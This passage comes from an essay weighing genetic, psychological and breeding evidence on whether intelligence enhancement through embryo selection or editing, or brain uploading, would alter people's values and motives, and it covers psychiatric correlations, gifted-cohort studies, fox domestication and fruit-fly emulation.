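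The positive figures apply only to what is left of knowledge after the subtraction, not to knowledge as a whole. Reasoning and knowledge have a genetic correlation of 0.49. If reaction time is ignored because its contribution is small, the genetic total for knowledge is 0.49 times the total for reasoning plus 0.87 times the remainder, with each measured in its own SDs. Taking −0.22 and +0.13 as typical correlations with schizophrenia, the correlation for knowledge as a whole is:

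0.49 × (−0.22) + 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0

So selecting for a large vocabulary would barely change the risk of schizophrenia. By the same calculation, selecting for reasoning would lower it. For a disorder that affects 1% of people, with the heritabilities used earlier, a one-SD genetic gain in reasoning would lower the rate to about 0.5%. A one-SD gain in the part of knowledge unrelated to reasoning would raise it to about 1.5%.

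In the mixed test behind the Nucleus score, people have two minutes to answer 13 verbal and numerical questions, and the scores of people who take it twice correlate at only 0.65. A company could change the expected side effects of its product by switching to a different test, even if both tests were sold as measures of intelligence.

For other conditions, too, the genetic correlations depend on which ability is measured. ADHD had negative genetic correlations with reasoning, with knowledge and with the part of education that the cognitive tests don't explain, ranging from −0.07 to −0.46, so selecting for either ability should make ADHD less common. Autism had a positive correlation with knowledge, though Londono-Correa and colleagues caution that this may not hold for rare variants, which can have large effects on autism. Alzheimer's disease was associated only with reasoning.

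Some variants have mixed effects. One version of a variant on chromosome 14 is associated with both a higher risk of schizophrenia and greater knowledge. Parents who selected against it to protect their daughter from schizophrenia would also very slightly lower her expected knowledge.

Most people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder love their families and know right from wrong, and treatment helps many of them, so a higher risk of mental illness isn't the same as a loss of human values. But both conditions can change how someone acts on their values, for example when a man stops speaking to his brother because of a delusion. Even a modest rise in the rate of psychosis would matter to anyone who hopes to give enhanced people a great deal of responsibility.

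### Aggression, manipulation and rule-breaking

Intelligence seems to have little overall connection with aggression or manipulativeness. In Stanek and Ones's averages, general mental ability has correlations of almost exactly zero with both Machiavellianism and lack of aggression. Fluid ability has a correlation of 0.20 with Machiavellianism, but this comes from only three samples. Fluid ability also has a correlation of 0.09 with a scale for not manipulating people, based on 71,738 participants. These two results point in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence that better problem-solvers are more ruthless.

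Schwaba and colleagues tested whether their polygenic scores for personality were associated with antisocial behaviour in Add Health, a long-running study of young Americans. Among participants considered at risk, those with a high score for neuroticism or a low one for agreeableness were more likely to have been suspended from school, run away from home and pulled a knife or gun on someone. Variants linked to ordinary personality are therefore also associated with serious misconduct.

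Even if selecting for intelligence lowered neuroticism, it wouldn't necessarily reduce antisocial behaviour. If intelligence has a genetic correlation of −0.16 with neuroticism, and neuroticism has one of 0.3 with antisocial behaviour (an illustrative figure), the genetic correlation between intelligence and antisocial behaviour could be anything from −0.99 to +0.89, so it has to be estimated directly.

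The negative genetic correlations between intelligence and ADHD are the closest thing to direct evidence about how selecting for intelligence would affect conduct. ADHD makes people more impulsive, and impulsive people get into trouble more often, so selecting for intelligence might reduce reckless misconduct. The correlations provide little evidence about whether it would also reduce planned misconduct, such as cheating a business partner.

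Like studies of psychopaths in prison, genetic studies based on suspensions, arrests or prison sentences miss people clever enough not to get caught. They could therefore make intelligence seem correlated with honesty even if clever people misbehave as often as others.

### Political beliefs

Studies of political belief come closest to measuring values. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards et al., 2024) compared people's answers on six political scales with their IQs and polygenic scores in more than 300 biological and adoptive families. Within families, people with higher polygenic scores were more socially liberal and less authoritarian than their siblings.

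Comparing people within families makes this much stronger evidence than a survey of unrelated people. It suggests that selecting for intelligence could change what people believe as well as how well they reason. But the size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample included only a few hundred families.

The study also does not show how the variants affect belief. The sister with the higher score might think more carefully about arguments for punishing people who break with tradition and decide that the arguments are weak. Or she might go to university, make liberal friends there and adopt their opinions. If the second explanation is right, the same variants could make her more authoritarian in a country where students were more authoritarian than other young people.

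Given the Center on Long-Term Risk's concern about fanatical ideologies, lower authoritarianism seems good, because authoritarian people are more inclined to follow a harsh leader. But conservative parents could reasonably object that clinics were pushing children away from their parents' values, even if unintentionally.

### What changes when researchers compare siblings

Genetic scores for personality predict unusually well within families. Schwaba and colleagues compared fraternal twins in about 7,700 families to see whether the twin with the higher genetic score for a trait also had more of that trait. On average, the scores predicted differences between twins as well as differences between unrelated people. Earlier findings they cite show that scores for other traits keep only part of their predictive strength within families: about 80% for cognitive ability, 75% for externalising problems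 (impulsive, rule-breaking behaviour) and 60% for education. At 80%, a gain of 7 IQ points calculated from unrelated people would be about 5.6 points between siblings.

Icelandic data also support the personality results. Schwaba and colleagues separated the effects of genetic variants that parents passed on from those of variants they didn't, which can affect a child only through upbringing or surroundings. Inherited variants accounted for about 96% of the personality scores' predictions, compared with 75% for education. Couples also have genetic correlations of only 0.01 to 0.04 for personality, whereas an earlier study found 0.37 for education. So the link between intelligence and low neuroticism probably doesn't arise mainly because intelligent parents provide calm homes.

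Neuroticism and agreeableness, the traits most closely related to emotional stability and concern for others, are partial exceptions. When Schwaba and colleagues ran a GWAS within families, its genetic correlation with the ordinary results was 0.75 ± 0.08 for neuroticism and 0.79 ± 0.09 for agreeableness. Both were significantly below 1, which means that ordinary studies pick up something besides the direct effects of a person's own variants.

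Schooling may also create some of the correlations. The same study found signs that education changes several personality traits. If variants for intelligence affect a girl's character mainly by keeping her in school until she is 25, the effect would depend on what schools and universities are like when she attends them. An enhanced child taught at home by an AI tutor might not show the effect.

The empathy study hasn't had an equivalent check, because Warrier and colleagues chose unrelated people. Tan and colleagues' results for education and body mass index show how much difference such a check can make. Confounding could also hide a real correlation. Suppose genetic variants linked to higher intelligence directly lowered empathy a little, but well-educated parents taught their children to be considerate. The two effects could cancel out in a study of unrelated people, while a comparison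 of siblings would reveal the direct effect.

### Who took part, and what they were asked

Most of this research relies on people's descriptions of themselves, which is less of a problem than it sounds. In Estonia, Schwaba and colleagues compared genetic results based on 73,983 people's descriptions of their own personalities with results based on descriptions of 20,269 people by someone close to them. The genetic correlation averaged 0.84 and was 0.95 for agreeableness, so the variants associated with calling oneself kind are largely the same as those associated with being called kind by a husband or friend.

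A friend's opinion is also limited, because friends see how someone behaves in everyday life, not how she would treat strangers if she ran a country and nobody could remove her. The questionnaires measure how much compassion people feel but not toward whom, so they can miss someone who is warm and generous to everyone she knows but supports the persecution of people she has never met.

Disagreeable people may be underrepresented in genetic studies. In the UK Biobank, people with more of the genetic variants associated with agreeableness and openness were more likely to complete optional questionnaires. If clever people with little concern for others tend not to volunteer, researchers will underestimate how many there are. The correlation between intelligence and concern for others could then be close to zero among volunteers but clearly negative in the whole population.

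Almost all the estimates also come from people of European ancestry, including everyone in the empathy analysis. When Schwaba and colleagues applied their scores to participants with African-like genomes in two American studies, the extraversion score predicted the trait in both studies and the neuroticism score did so in one. The scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness didn't reliably predict those traits in either. One reason is that the variants in a score are usually markers for others nearby, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations. A Nigerian couple choosing an embryo would therefore have a less accurate intelligence score than a Norwegian couple, and almost no information about what else their choice might change.

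## Whether the findings hold for very large gains in intelligence

Nearly everything geneticists know about intelligence and character comes from people within two or three standard deviations of the average. That evidence is enough for a couple choosing among ten embryos, because their child will almost certainly fall in the same range. Benson-Tilsen hopes for people seven standard deviations above the average, and nobody has studied the character of anyone that intelligent.

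### How few people there are to observe

On a bell curve, people become rarer by a larger factor with each step away from the average. The table is based on a world population of 8.2 billion and the assumption that intelligence follows a bell curve even at the extremes, which nobody can check. The last column is for a random sample about as large as the UK Biobank.

| SDs above average | IQ | How rare | Expected number alive | Expected number in a sample of 500,000 |
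|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 190 million | 11,400 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 | 16 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 | Probably none |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 | None |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | Probably none | None |

Researchers need about 400 people in each group to detect a drop of a fifth of an SD in average concern for others. To study people five SDs above the mean in intelligence, they would have to find and test one in six of those alive. Fewer than 400 people in the world are six SDs above the mean. Ordinary IQ tests couldn't identify people at these levels, because people at four and five SDs would both get nearly every question right.

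### How a reassuring correlation can mislead

A correlation describes the straight line that best fits the data. If the true relationship is a curve, the line can be accurate for most people and badly wrong at the extremes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that concern for others changes like this:

change in concern = −0.02 × (SDs of intelligence from the average)²

Suppose concern for others fell in proportion to the square of a person's distance from average intelligence. People one SD above average would be only 0.02 SDs less concerned for others than people of average intelligence, but the drop would be 0.32 SDs at four SDs above average and 0.98 at seven. Because concern would fall equally on both sides of the average, its correlation with intelligence across the whole population would be zero. A geneticist could correctly report that the two were uncorrelated, even though people at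 seven SDs cared much less about others than people of average intelligence did.

Researchers could detect this curve without finding anyone seven SDs above average. If the curve is real, people more than two SDs above average would score about 0.10 SDs lower on concern than people in the middle, and a large study that measures concern could detect a gap of that size.

The relationship between intelligence and other traits can also level off. If clever people worry less because they find everyday problems easier to solve, further gains in intelligence should reduce worry by less once most of those problems are easy. In that case, a straight-line extrapolation would overestimate the side effects of a large gain.

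Variants may also interact. A GWAS estimates a variant's average effect across study participants' genomes, and that effect might be different in a very unusual genome. How unusual an enhanced genome would be depends on how many variants affect intelligence. In Benson-Tilsen's coin example, if 7,000 of the coins are genetic, an enhanced person has 3,850 genetic heads (55%) instead of the usual 3,500 (50%). Any two favourable variants occur together in 25% of ordinary people and would do so in about 30% of enhanced people, so almost no pair would be new. If intelligence depended on only 49 equal coins, a person at seven SDs would need heads on every one, a combination that has probably never existed. Even with thousands of variants, there could be a threshold effect, for example if many of them each made neurons slightly more excitable until the brain could no longer compensate.

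Stronger selection on test scores also produces larger increases in any unrelated traits that raise them. Suppose 64% of the genetic variation in scores reflects intelligence and the other 36% reflects traits such as competitiveness or a wish to please examiners. A child whose genetic total for the test was seven SDs above average would then be about 5.6 SDs above average in intelligence and 4.2 SDs above average in the mixture of other traits. No single trait would rise that much, because the mixture contains many, but the child could easily be unusually competitive. In a child chosen from ten embryos, the mixture would rise by less than 0.3 SDs.

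This problem is worse because editors would choose the variants with the largest estimated effects, and some of those estimates are large only by chance. If the chosen variants raise IQ by half as much as expected, an editor who still wants the full gain must change about twice as many. Each variant still has its full effect on temperament, so the side effects per IQ point double.

### The most able people anyone has followed

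A few famous examples are poor evidence that enhancement is safe, because anyone can choose ones that fit their view. People who expect it to be safe sometimes point out that Einstein and von Neumann weren't psychopaths. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) provides much better evidence. According to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50 year study teach us about giftedness* (2022), it has more than 5,000 participants, and researchers have followed three groups of them from the age of 12 or 13 to about 50.

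The study found most of them by giving 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Because the exam is meant for people about four years older, it can separate children who would all get full marks on a test for their own age. This matters because the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, as *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) points out. The paper also describes 320 SMPY participants and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics or verbal reasoning. Nearly all of these had estimated IQs of at least 160. Some scored so close to full marks that even the SAT couldn't show how able they were.

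At least some benefits of intelligence seem to continue up to about four SDs above the mean. Of the 320, 44% earned doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population. People in the top quarter of the top 1% were also more likely than those in the bottom quarter to publish research or earn a very high income.

The lives of people gifted in mathematics and science give no sign of strange values. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning for about four decades. They did very well at work, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. They were also highly satisfied with their lives, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows*. Lubinski and Benbow found that they disagreed as much as other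 people do about how much of life to give to a career. *Work preferences, life values, and personal views of top math/science graduate students* (Ferriman, 2008) examined 530 outstanding students at 25 and again at 35. Men and women had different priorities, and some of the differences were larger among parents, as one would expect if their priorities responded to ordinary life.

Some children in the study also answered a questionnaire about six kinds of values: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. Their answers were fairly stable over 15 to 20 years and helped to predict their careers. A separate group of elite science and engineering students had especially strong theoretical values and were less religious. But the questionnaire can't show whether very able people care less about others overall, because people have to rank the six values against each other.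 A girl who loves ideas will score lower on something else, even if she cares about people as much as her friends do.

Career success can't either, since a man can get tenure, enjoy his life and still treat his students terribly. Among the elite science students, those who became leaders in their fields had scored higher on self-confidence and dominance, and lower on a scale of unfavourable characteristics. Everyone in that comparison was very able, so it is better evidence of who becomes influential than of how intelligence affects character.

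The selection of participants could also hide problems. Children entered through talent searches, which probably missed many whose parents or schools took no interest, and people in prison or estranged from everyone may be less likely to answer a questionnaire at 50. The most able group, at 320 people, is small too. It would include about 3 psychopaths if the rate were 1%, and about 6 if it were 2%. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the study couldn't have reliably told the two rates apart even if researchers had tested everyone for psychopathy.

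### Mental health at the top of the range

Some earlier research suggested that very intelligent people have more mental illness, but one prominent study recruited members of Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. People often take such tests because somebody has noticed a problem, and then choose whether to join, so members may not be typical of very intelligent people. To avoid this bias, *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) compared 16,137 UK Biobank participants whose intelligence was more than two standard deviations above the British average with 236,273 in the middle of the range.

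The cleverer group had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. They felt less isolated, and their average neuroticism was 0.12 SDs lower. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference in the other mental disorders they examined. The cleverer group also had more allergies and 93% higher odds of short-sightedness.

There are also slight signs in these results that effects flatten out as intelligence rises. People more than two SDs *below* average in intelligence were 0.22 SDs more neurotic than the middle group, nearly twice the difference between the middle and top groups. If that pattern continued, a very large gain in intelligence would reduce neuroticism by less than a linear trend predicts.

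The cleverer group had 38% lower odds of having suffered childhood abuse, though. A safe childhood could make people both calmer and better at tests, and embryo selection wouldn't provide one. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, which covers a total population of men, helps with this problem by comparing brothers. The brother with higher ability was still less likely to have a mental disorder, and the risk didn't rise again among the most able men.

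Bipolar disorder may be an exception, because in the same study it didn't have the strong link with low ability that other disorders had. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-running studies in which able people were more likely to develop it. The review urges caution, partly because neither study set out to examine gifted children and one counted anyone with an IQ above 115 as able. Williams and colleagues can't settle the question, because the UK Biobank has too few people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

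Even this large study provides little evidence about people four SDs above the mean, let alone seven. On a bell curve, people more than two SDs above the mean have an average IQ of about 136, and only a few dozen of the 16,137 are likely to be above 160. UK Biobank volunteers are also healthier than the general population. The study would be big enough to detect the curve imagined earlier, but concern for others wasn't among the traits it compared.

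### What a century of breeding shows

Plant breeders have pushed traits much further beyond their natural range than anyone has in people. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for higher or lower oil and protein content. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the original plants had 4–6% oil and 8–12% protein. After 100 generations, the high and low oil lines had 20% and 1% oil, and the high and low protein lines had 32% and 4% protein.

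*Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the high lines were still changing after all that time, while the low lines had levelled off. Oil can't fall below zero, and a seed with too little protein won't grow. The low lines still had genetic variation, however. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that breeders got a rapid response when they reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations.

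This is good evidence that many small genetic effects can keep adding up well outside the range in which they began. After 70 generations, researchers crossed the high and low oil lines to find the regions of the genome responsible for the difference. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that they found at least 50, none of which accounted for more than 2% of it. The effects were also similar in the pure lines and the crosses, whereas they should have differed more if interactions between genes had been very important. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports a similar pattern in the Virginia chicken lines, which breeders selected for high or low body weight.

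But the maize breeders, like mouse breeders, could measure every generation. Making a child at seven SDs from today's GWAS results would be more like estimating every genetic effect in 1896 and planting the final maize the next spring, with no generations in between to measure.

Oil content also isn't evidence about temperament. The Virginia chickens are slightly more relevant, because birds in the heavy line tend to overeat and some in the light line hardly eat at all. Breeders who selected for weight also changed the birds' motivation, because appetite helps determine weight.

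### The farm foxes

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began a Russian experiment that selected silver foxes from fur farms directly for temperament. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* explains that he started with 30 males and 100 females and bred only from foxes that acted friendly towards people, for example by wagging their tails. In each generation, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents.

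If tameness follows a bell curve, selection this strong would make the parents about 1.7 SDs tamer on average than their generation. With an illustrative heritability of 0.35, tameness would rise by about 0.6 SDs per generation, so a gain of seven SDs would take about twelve generations.

The foxes became much friendlier. They also seemed to develop floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, and many biologists concluded that selecting for tameness alone had produced all these changes. If so, selecting hard for one mental trait could change many traits with no obvious connection to it.

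Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this reading in a December 2019 paper, arguing that farmers in Canada had already been breeding the foxes' ancestors. *Fear and Foxes* describes the evidence, which includes DNA. Farmers on Prince Edward Island had kept foxes that had beautiful fur and would reproduce in captivity, and these foxes contributed to the Russian fur industry. *Being a Dog* says the population had already been through more than 50 generations of selection for docility. Some of the famous traits could therefore have been present before Belyaev started. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after his death, replied with colleagues in 2020 that the Canadian foxes were very different from the ones the experiment produced.

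Other work weakens the idea that tameness brings a fixed set of traits. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals have only some of them. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes that domestication produces such traits by disrupting reproduction. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* finds that dogs' colouring didn't predict their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

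For someone worried about values, the foxes' fear response matters more than the argument about ears and tails. *Being a Dog* reports that the tame foxes had much less cortisol in their blood and that their adrenal glands reacted less strongly. This side effect is much less surprising than a curly tail, because fear and tameness are closely related. By analogy, selecting for intelligence is most likely to have side effects on traits that use the brain's learning systems, such as curiosity, patience and the pleasure people take in rewards, all of which are part of what a person cares about.

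### The mice with extra neurons

The reader who warned Benson-Tilsen about antisocial mice didn't name a study. The closest match is an experiment Wei-Qun Fang, Nancy Ip and colleagues published in 2014. They gave mouse embryos a drug that increased the number of neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. The extra neurons formed abnormal connections, and the mice behaved in ways the researchers compared to autism. Their summary doesn't mention aggression, so the study supports only part of the reader's claim.

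In other mice, mutations in the *Dvl* family of genes enlarged the brain before birth and led to abnormal social behaviour in adulthood. Researchers prevented this behaviour by giving the embryos a drug at the right stage of development, which suggests that disrupted brain growth caused it.

There is no sign that the mice were clever, so none of this shows that cleverness makes mice unsociable. Merkler, Ip and Sakata (2025), in *Developmental overproduction of cortical superficial neurons impairs adult auditory cortical processing*, found that extra neurons made the adult brain worse at processing sound. The experiments also made one large change to development, whereas a genome editor would combine many small variants that healthy people already carry. The results are a stronger warning against trying to exceed the human range simply by growing a bigger brain.

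### Algernon's law

Evolution also gives a reason to expect drawbacks. If a simple genetic change could make people much smarter without any, natural selection should have spread it long ago. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this idea Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last.

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's essay *The Wisdom of Nature* sets out important exceptions to this argument. One is that circumstances have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but isn't for most people now. Large heads made birth more dangerous before surgeons could deliver babies safely by Caesarean section. Another exception is that evolution can't produce every improvement, for example when several changes help only in combination and each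 is harmful alone.

Natural selection also has little power over variants with tiny effects. In a population that behaves genetically like one of 10,000 people, a common estimate for much of human prehistory, chance largely determines what happens to any variant that changes the expected number of surviving children by less than about 1 in 20,000. Many variants that slightly raise intelligence could have stayed uncommon for that reason. New harmful mutations also keep appearing, and selection takes a long time to remove the mild ones. So Algernon's law is a good reason to doubt that a single gene or drug could add 50 IQ points, but a much weaker objection to combining thousands of variants with small effects.

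The last exception is the most relevant to values. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which often isn't what people want. If intelligence has a hidden drawback, Algernon's law implies only that it left our ancestors with fewer surviving children. The drawback could be a larger appetite, a difficult birth or poor eyesight. Williams and colleagues found that short-sightedness was much more common among intelligent people, even after allowing for education, and they think shared genes are the most likely explanation. Short-sightedness might have caused a hunter to starve, but people can now correct it with glasses, and it doesn't make them love their children any less.

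Higher intelligence could also have reduced reproduction by changing people's motives. Cleverer people might have had fewer children because they preferred to do other things or cared less about their relatives. But a man who was reluctant to attack his neighbours and take their land might have left fewer descendants too, and most people would be glad if enhancement made that reluctance more common.

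## How much of the brain an upload must reproduce to keep a person's motives

An upload's character might differ from the original person's because of what engineers leave out of the model. They can't record everything in a brain, so they have to decide which details matter. A detail that has no effect on a person's arithmetic may greatly affect how she feels about her brother.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of abstract modules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. Level 4 has individual neurons that fire and synapses (the junctions between neurons) that change. Level 5 adds the ion channels and voltages that make each neuron respond in its own way, level 6 adds the concentrations of chemical messengers, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. In an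 informal poll at a 2007 workshop, the consensus was that human emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought some parts might need level 8 or 9 at first. In a later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, the estimate was centred on roughly level 5.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, doesn't think the document is really a roadmap. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he complains that it concentrates on scanning the brain's structure and neglects system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from how it responds. He considers this problem fundamental to choosing a level of detail. Nobody can tell whether a simple model of a synapse is good enough without knowing what the synapse contributes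 to the rest of the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale, the brain's details matter only through a few summary quantities. Similarly, someone can emulate an old games console by copying its logic without modelling the current in every wire. If the brain's cut-off is at the synapse, an emulation could replace the synapse's internal chemistry with a simple rule for how strongly one neuron affects another. If there is no cut-off, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

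They also suggest that an emulation might be practically indistinguishable from the original if its errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. That test is too lenient for motives if the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose noise raises or lowers Maria's wish to phone her brother by about 1 unit each evening, while a modelling error lowers her upload's wish by 0.1. Nobody could see the difference on any one evening, but over 1,000 evenings the noise averages out to about 0.03 units while the error remains 0.1.

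### What each layer of detail might contribute

The brain's wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which, may determine what a person has feelings about. A man with Capgras delusion, for example, recognises his wife's face but insists that she is an impostor. The usual explanation is that damage has cut the pathway linking recognition of her face to the warmth he used to feel towards her. If tracing software missed the same pathway in a person's brain, the upload might know everything about her brother but feel nothing when he rang.

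Synapse strengths probably store much of what a person has learned to love or fear. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues switched off a rat's learned fear by weakening synapses in its amygdala, a region important for fear, and brought the fear back by strengthening them. A wiring diagram is only a rough guide to these strengths. It records how many synapses join two neurons but leaves out each synapse's exact strength and delay, as well as the neurons' electrical properties (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

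Those electrical properties vary between types of neuron, and they may affect mood. In a small 2015 study, Jerome Mertens and colleagues grew neurons from the skin cells of people with bipolar disorder and found them unusually excitable. Lithium reduced this excitability only in neurons from donors whom lithium had helped. So if modellers made one type of neuron slightly too excitable, a placid person's upload might conceivably have the grand ambitions typical of mania.

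Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole circuits respond and affect how much effort a reward seems worth. They can also reach neurons that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm with 300 neurons, and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often went to different places from those expected from the wiring. Biologists have matched the worm's signalling peptides with receptors in 461 pairings, some of which work within seconds and others over hours.

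The human brain has roughly equal numbers of neurons and glia, its other main cells. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put young zebrafish in a virtual world where swimming didn't move them forward. Certain glia in effect tallied the failed attempts, and when the tally was high enough the fish stopped trying. Disabling those cells made the fish less likely to give up. If human glia do anything similar, leaving them out of an upload could make a patient person stubborn.

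Gene activity can maintain a craving for a long time. When mice receive cocaine repeatedly, a protein called ΔFosB builds up in their reward circuits and stays there for weeks, and mice with extra ΔFosB respond more strongly to the drug. Hormones also affect motives. Men whose doctors suppress testosterone to treat prostate cancer usually lose much of their sexual desire. Hormones come mostly from glands outside the skull, so even a perfect brain scan would miss their source, and somebody would have to choose an upload's hormone levels along with the rest of its simulated body.

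An upload may still not need to contain every protein, because engineers may have to measure finer details than they need to simulate. If ΔFosB matters only because it makes certain synapses more responsive, they could read the amount from the scan, adjust those synapses and leave the protein out. That would be enough for the upload's first day, but to reproduce how a craving fades over the following months, they would also need a rule for how the protein builds up and breaks down. Zanichelli and colleagues regard how much detail an emulation needs as an empirical question, and nobody has answered it for any animal.

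### Reproducing a behaviour and reproducing an individual

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for banana. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the company's chief executive then announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The model has about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* traces it to a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Philip Shiu and colleagues.

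The 2024 model is simple. Mineault explains that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold, delay and other settings. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, found by trial and error. Even so, when its sugar-sensing neurons were activated, the model correctly predicted which neurons a fly needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts the model's accuracy at 95%, and Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* puts it at 91%.

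This is good evidence that wiring alone can account for some inborn behaviour, so an upload may not need fine detail everywhere. But all healthy flies feed and groom, and the model reproduces nothing that would distinguish one fly from another. Cuarto Poder reports that the model's connections never change, so the simulated fly can't form long-term memories. The original scan didn't include the body, so the brain's signals trigger movement patterns from a separate model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* asks researchers to agree on definitions and success criteria before they claim an upload.

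A second wave of fly videos came out in September, after researchers released the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. One seemed to show a fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Its maker said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, and Mineault says it hardly used what it saw. Many of the other demonstrations added so much training that the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

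Models of the worm have a different weakness in that they don't represent any particular worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one that reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, and another that learned to predict neural activity from recordings of 284 worms. Pooling the recordings provides more data, but even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, which may help explain why they behave differently.

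Nobody has got that far with a mouse. According to the same survey, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer, but they didn't copy the cortex of any individual mouse. The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a complete mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

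These achievements do not count as uploading under Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success. A species-generic emulation must show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. An individual emulation must also resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other, and keep most of the original's memories and skills. If the original was a familiar animal, people who knew the animal should recognise the emulation.

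Even the individual criterion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose any two people's brains differ by 10 on some scale. A model that differed from Maria's brain by 9, and from everyone else's by more than 9, would be closer to her brain than to any other, but still almost as different from it as a stranger's brain is. The criterion also mentions memories and skills but not motives. Motives are missing too from another of their criteria, that the emulation can fill a human social role, such as a job. MIRI had this criterion in mind when it asked Koene how much detail an emulation needs.

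### What neuroscientists think structure stores

Technicians scan a brain after it has stopped working, so uploading can preserve a person's motives only if they survive in the brain's structure. Evidence from heart surgery suggests that they do. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient until electrical activity in the brain stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has little effect on long-term memory or personality. A woman who wakes up from such an operation still loves her children, so her love can't have depended on continuous electrical activity. But her brain also kept its proteins, glia and supply of hormones, so the operation doesn't show which of these her love depends on.

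Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that it does so mainly through the pattern and strength of connections rather than molecular or subcellular details. Only 45.6% agreed that scientists could in principle read a specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static map of the brain that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. These answers are compatible, because a memory could be stored in connections that nobody could interpret without also observing brain activity. 46.5% thought that recordings of changing neural activity might be necessary.

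Survey respondents also gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that a brain whose structure had been chemically preserved under ideal conditions would contain enough information to decode at least some memories. Their median estimate for the chance of producing an emulation that accurately reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's brain cells while it was alive. The difference matters for human uploads because doctors can record individual neurons only in tiny parts of a patient's brain.

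Respondents disagreed sharply on the decoding question. Their answers clustered around 75% and 10%, with relatively few near 50%. The median was 30% among specialists in memory storage and 50% among people from a computational neuroscience conference, though the difference could be due to chance. Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded to the invitation. The invitation didn't mention emulation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts were over-represented.

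The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Eon's schedule for a mouse is far shorter, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. The gap may partly come from different definitions, since the survey required an emulation to behave indistinguishably from the original animal, and no simulated fly shown on video comes close to that.

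The survey did not cover motives. Someone could recover Maria's memory of her brother's birthday, and even of having enjoyed it, without recovering whatever makes her want to see him again. The survey is therefore weak evidence about motives, although someone who thinks even a password can't be recovered is presumably no more optimistic about recovering affection.

### Drives below the cortex

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen expects the value-laden structures below the cortex to be harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied. Recent atlases that sort brain cells by their active genes allow a partial test of whether they are more varied.

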